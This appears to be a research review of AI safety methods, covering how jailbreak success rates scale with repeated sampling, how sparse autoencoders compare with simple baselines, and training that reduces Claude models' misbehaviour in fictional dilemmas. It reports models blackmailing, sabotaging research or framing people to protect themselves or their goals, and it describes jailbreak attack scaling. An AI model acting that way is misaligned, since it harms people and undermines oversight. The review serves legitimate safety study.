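Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that a strong enough attack makes the failure rate fall faster than a power law. They sampled answers repeatedly from open-weight Llama and OLMo models, with and without optimised text added to the requests. Without the added text, the failure rate fell roughly as C N^(−ν), a power law in the number of samples N. With it, the failure rate could fall as C N^(−ν) e^(−μN), which is exponential at large N. The faster decline was clear on Llama-3.2-3B, but a stronger GPT model still followed the power law under attack.

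In their explanation, the power law holds as long as some requests have a chance of a harmful answer arbitrarily close to zero on each attempt. If the attack gives every request at least some minimum chance, its failure rate eventually falls exponentially instead. With a minimum of 1% per attempt, for example, the attack's failure rate after 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli argues that there is no fixed exponent, and that an exponential crossover can come from using too few requests. He tested Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, though only two Qwen models received 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests. On the 7B Qwen model, with the stricter grader, the slope of the failure rate on logarithmic axes rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. Hughes and colleagues' formula predicts some rise, because failure rates near 100% can change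 little at first, but when fitted to the first 100 attempts it predicted a rise only to 0.28. No single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures in this range, so the number of requests doesn't explain the rise.

Biroli attributes the crossover to a simpler cause. Every finite test set has a hardest request. Once the others no longer fail, that request determines the failure rate, which then falls exponentially, as in the three-request example above. When Biroli took random subsets of the requests, the exponential decline began later in larger subsets.

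Grader mistakes can produce the same effect. With the more lenient of Biroli's two graders, the exponential decline on the smaller Qwen model began at around 100 attempts. A human check of 97 answers to the 20 hardest requests, all flagged only by this grader, found that two were harmful. The false alarms kept the measured success rate on those requests from falling below a minimum, though the model's true rate had no such minimum. With the stricter grader, Biroli expects the decline to begin only at about 20,000 attempts.

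This does not refute Halder and colleagues, because their exponential results come from optimised attacks, and Biroli states that his model does not describe iterative attacks like these. His main experiments added random noise to the attacked model's internal representation of each request, with a smaller check on the character changes that Hughes and colleagues used. Halder and colleagues' June 2026 account predates his September paper and so does not answer it. Adding more hard requests to their experiments would help to show whether the crossover comes from a small dataset or a real minimum success rate. It should move to larger N in the first case and stay in roughly the same place in the second.

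The evidence for a drifting exponent is stronger, because the errors elsewhere are in the same direction. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low where success was high, and Feng and colleagues found that their method underestimates more often than it overestimates. Assuming a fixed exponent would cause both errors if the true exponent rises with N.

Biroli's replacement has five fitted constants and extrapolates better. When it was fitted to the first 100 variations, using the stricter grader, its predictions of the remaining failure rate were typically off by 4% to 7% on the two Qwen models at up to 10,000 attempts. The beta approach was off by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, and the power law by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. However, his fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts. The result is good evidence about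 the shape of the curve, but forecasting it this way still takes a lot of compute.

### How far to trust a forecast

How much these errors matter depends on what the forecast is for. If the true failure rate is 5%, a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.6 would be about 3% or 8%, so the predicted success rate would be off by two or three percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether random variation will beat an elaborate attack can often accept that. The choice of formula matters more to a developer who serves a model to millions of people and cares about the failures of the safeguards. Kazdan and colleagues note that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than they make in their tests.

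A forecast can also be too high if the success rate levels off below 100%. All the formulas above, in their basic form, predict that enough attempts will succeed on every request. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their method may do so, but they infer this from the shape of the curve, without direct evidence. A filter might block some requests however often an attacker tries. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran fitted a saturating exponential, which also levels off, to four kinds of jailbreak attack, and measured the budget for all four by the computation used.

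Small runs can't reveal such a ceiling. A request that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of being unbroken after 100 attempts and a 37% chance after 10,000, so it looks much like a request that can never succeed. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet example, about 35 of the 159 requests were still unbroken at N = 10,000. The forecast of 88% at N = 100,000 is a guess about how many of those 35 will break. If none of them can be broken, the rate will stay at 78%, and if the exponent rises, the rate will exceed 88%.

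Researchers can test a forecast on their own data before relying on it by fitting the formula to the first tenth of the attempts and comparing its predictions for the rest with what happened. If the forecast fails inside the measured range, they have no reason to trust it outside. If it succeeds, extrapolating a further tenfold is reasonable for comparing methods, since Hughes and colleagues and Feng and colleagues tested forecasts over about that distance. Researchers should also repeat the exercise with half of the requests left out. If the forecast changes greatly, it depends on a handful of hard cases.

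## Where simple baselines have won and lost in safety research

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, offers some of the clearest comparisons outside jailbreaking. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A linear probe is far simpler. It is a weighted sum of the activations that researchers fit to labelled examples to detect one chosen concept.

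Best-of-N is a simple method that scales, because its results improve with more attempts. Other simple methods gain little from scale. Subtracting one average of activations from another, for example, takes almost no computation, but ten times the data would change the answer only slightly. When a method like this beats an elaborate one, the result is little evidence of what would happen with a larger budget.

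### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks, using two sizes of Google's open-weight model Gemma 2. The steering task is to make the model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers, and the detection task is to tell whether a text contains the concept. The comparison used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model.

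A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the averages for the main methods:

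| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | 0.71 | 0.77 | not tested |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (the paper's new method) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.917 |
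| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs at steering. It matched the best fine-tuning method on the smaller model and beat it on the larger one, while the SAE scores hardly changed between the two. Prompting therefore seems to be scalable as well as simple, since a more capable model follows instructions better, but two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

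The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the sparse autoencoder. Because a baseline that is strong on one task can be nearly useless on a related one, researchers have to choose a baseline for each task. ReFT-r1, a more elaborate method that learns to detect and steer at the same time, scored more than twice as high at steering as difference in means, which finds a direction by subtracting average activations.

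Counting words scored 0.914 on detection without access to the model's activations. Its simple baseline strength, the share of the best method's gain over guessing that it achieves, is 0.414/0.442, or 0.94. Wu and colleagues explain that word counts pick up statistical quirks in the test texts, which a language model wrote. The detection task is therefore a poor test of the value of looking inside a model.

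Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive at concept detection or steering. But the other methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas SAEs learn without labels. When the researchers used those examples to choose the best SAE feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. They attributed part of the poor result to the automatically written feature descriptions.

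In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on that explanation. They matched SAE features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each. With features from several forums, the SAEs steered the 9B model about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' tests. Prompting still did better, although Jørgensen and Hansen say in the paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

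The match with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen reused the old LoRA score instead of running LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Their comparison of SAEs with prompting is better evidence because both methods were tested on the same concepts. The two methods were almost equally good at getting the concept into the answer, so most of the remaining gap must come from the SAE answers being less fluent or less relevant. Poor feature descriptions evidently held SAEs back in the original test. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be of little use in production.

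### Detecting harmful intent

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes in settings where concepts are hard to detect. They reasoned that these settings would favour sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because a probe built from interpretable features would be more likely to find the right pattern. SAE probes won on some datasets, but with many datasets any reasonable method will come first on a few by luck. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a combination of ordinary methods improved its results. It brought no consistent improvement, whereas combining random variation with optimisation did improve jailbreaking.

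The team also used SAEs to find misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they recall that they were misled by promising SAE results several times, and that the advantage vanished whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They also describe their final results there as "substantially more negative" than those they had announced a few months earlier.

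In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to everyday safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that the training set did not contain. They expected probes built from a few SAE features to work better on the unfamiliar prompts, because such probes are less able to learn accidental patterns.

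The ordinary linear probe generalized better, with nearly perfect results even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted that data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that SAEs discard some relevant information.

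The set-up slightly favoured the linear probe. Smith and colleagues had used SAE features to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, and removed them before the comparison. Otherwise the probe might have learned the formatting instead of the intent. They acknowledge this, but think they could have found the differences without SAEs given more time. They lowered the priority of basic SAE research, but still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour in models. The linear probe won here because it was accurate and took little compute. Its score was already so close to perfect that the experiment could not test whether it improves with more data.

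SAEs have since failed an easier test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that they recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data, although they explained 71% of the variance. On real activations, SAEs with partly random features or activation patterns were as interpretable as fully trained ones. The partly random SAEs serve the same purpose as a trivial predictor, so a score they can reach is no evidence that training found anything.

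Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, has since changed his team's direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for testing interpretability on measurable tasks linked to safety goals. Its example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In that work, simple activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations, worked better than more complex methods. In *AxBench*, the same kind of steering was the more complex option and lost to prompting, so whether a method counts as the simple baseline depends on the alternatives.

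### What the SAE results count against

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued that the DeepMind experiment really tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than SAEs themselves. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts, he said, a probe limited to a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. He would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use.

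A DeepMind researcher replied that a slightly worse SAE probe would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concept. The researcher also said that the team had changed course because of several failures, not this one alone. Marks's objection limits what the probing result shows about SAEs in general, but the linear probe is still the better tool for detecting harmful prompts.

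Good baselines have changed Marks's own view, and he now thinks interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than he had expected. His team ran an auditing game, in which researchers search for a problem that others have planted in a model, and found that searching the training data by meaning worked well without any interpretability. In another experiment, he and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, but deleting gendered words also worked well.

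He still sees a use for it when the data a simple method needs does not exist. A linear probe for honesty, for example, needs examples that separate what a model believes from what it thinks its user believes, and these may be hard to collect. Another participant doubted that this would often happen, because researchers could put the effort that goes into interpretability into creating the data instead. The two disagree about how much effort it takes to create labelled data, which a fair budget should include but a comparison on a ready-made labelled dataset leaves out.

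### When the simple method improves the wrong score

In alignment training, a more elaborate method has beaten the obvious simple one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent can protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

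The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on similar dilemmas. They collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well, roughly 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but training on them reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts using extra instructions that led the AI to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

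Direct training scored better on the test with more data, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Someone who saw only the rising test scores would think it was a good scalable method, and might have predicted the next score well without learning anything about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Direct training also made the test less useful, because a model that has practised on similar cases can pass it without having improved in general.

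The alternative used conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these matched the result of 85 million tokens of direct training, and the model did better on an older version of the automated audit. Two released models provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because they differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

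The advice dataset was small but took several steps to make. A model drafted each scenario from a section of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and then revised it. The model then wrote a response and rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. This final rewrite accounted for nearly all the benefit. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Skipping the scenario revision instead gave a rate of 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full method.

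The comparison counts only training tokens and leaves out the compute used to draft and rewrite the advice, so the 28-fold saving in data overstates the saving in total compute. The ablation that removed the final rewrite also doesn't rule out that a simpler pipeline with a stronger model would do as well. Kutasov and colleagues expect newer models to be able to merge some of the steps.

A plainer method from the same work also carried over to new situations. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large, carefully built set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Larger sets tended to do better on cases the method had not been designed to match, which suggests that the method scales,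 although the content of the sets also differed.

Researchers can guard against a misleading win by scoring every method on a second test that none of them trained on, though even that may not be enough. In *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a 2026 account of AI agents that develop alignment training, Anthropic warns that audits like its Petri tool are only proxies for real misbehaviour. It had also not checked whether the project's gains would last through extensive further training.

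### Objections to the rule

A surprising win for a simple method is more newsworthy than a finding that an elaborate method was worth the added complexity, so published cases may exaggerate how often simple methods win. This bias is less likely to have affected the SAE results than most. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped for the opposite result, and the DeepMind team had put a lot of work into SAEs and did not think its findings suited a paper. But Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two should not count as independent confirmations. Researchers can remove the bias by choosing a set of published methods in advance and running a baseline against every one, as Ellington and colleagues did for other sciences.

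Poor tuning can also decide which method wins. Kantamneni and colleagues' early results favoured SAEs because the baselines were too weak, and Jørgensen and Hansen showed that better-chosen features would have made the SAEs in *AxBench* stronger. A baseline can also be over-tuned if researchers try dozens of simple methods and report whichever scores highest on the final test, since one may match the new method by luck.

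Jørgensen and Hansen raise a related complaint, that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because Gemma's developers had already trained it to follow instructions. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to steer the model, since that training has already been done. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know what a feature represents, because steering with the feature tests whether its label is right, which a prompt cannot do.

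A commenter on Perez's interview about choosing projects made a broader criticism of the style of research that produces such baselines. The commenter argued that Perez's approach amounts to starting from whatever looks quick and easy and following what other people are discussing. They expected this to yield publications and attention but "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because someone else would probably have done similar work anyway.

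Perez replied that part of the disagreement is probably about whether alignment research is short of ideas or short of people to carry them out. He believes that some existing research programmes are promising and that quick, competent work could double the progress on them. He added that anyone who thinks those programmes are poor should not follow his approach. He also said that he sometimes works backwards from a problem, as in his research on sleeper agents, which are models with hidden behaviour that survives safety training.

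The criticism is about which questions to study, while the baseline rule applies to any question. But the two are connected, because a preference for fast experiments favours problems that are easy to score. In the interview, Perez treats it as a warning sign if one round of experiments takes more than a day or if the first takes a month to prepare. He allows exceptions, suggesting that reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train chatbots, may have been worth many months of preparation. He also considers quick experiments less useful where researchers must first work out what is worth demonstrating, or where earlier work has used up the easy ideas.

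In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez says his criteria for successful collaborators apply to highly experimental work on language models, "excluding interpretability". It is unclear whether that limit also applies to all his other tips. Even so, it would be wrong to cite him as the authority for the SAE comparisons. The researchers who ran them concluded from their own results that strong baselines were needed.
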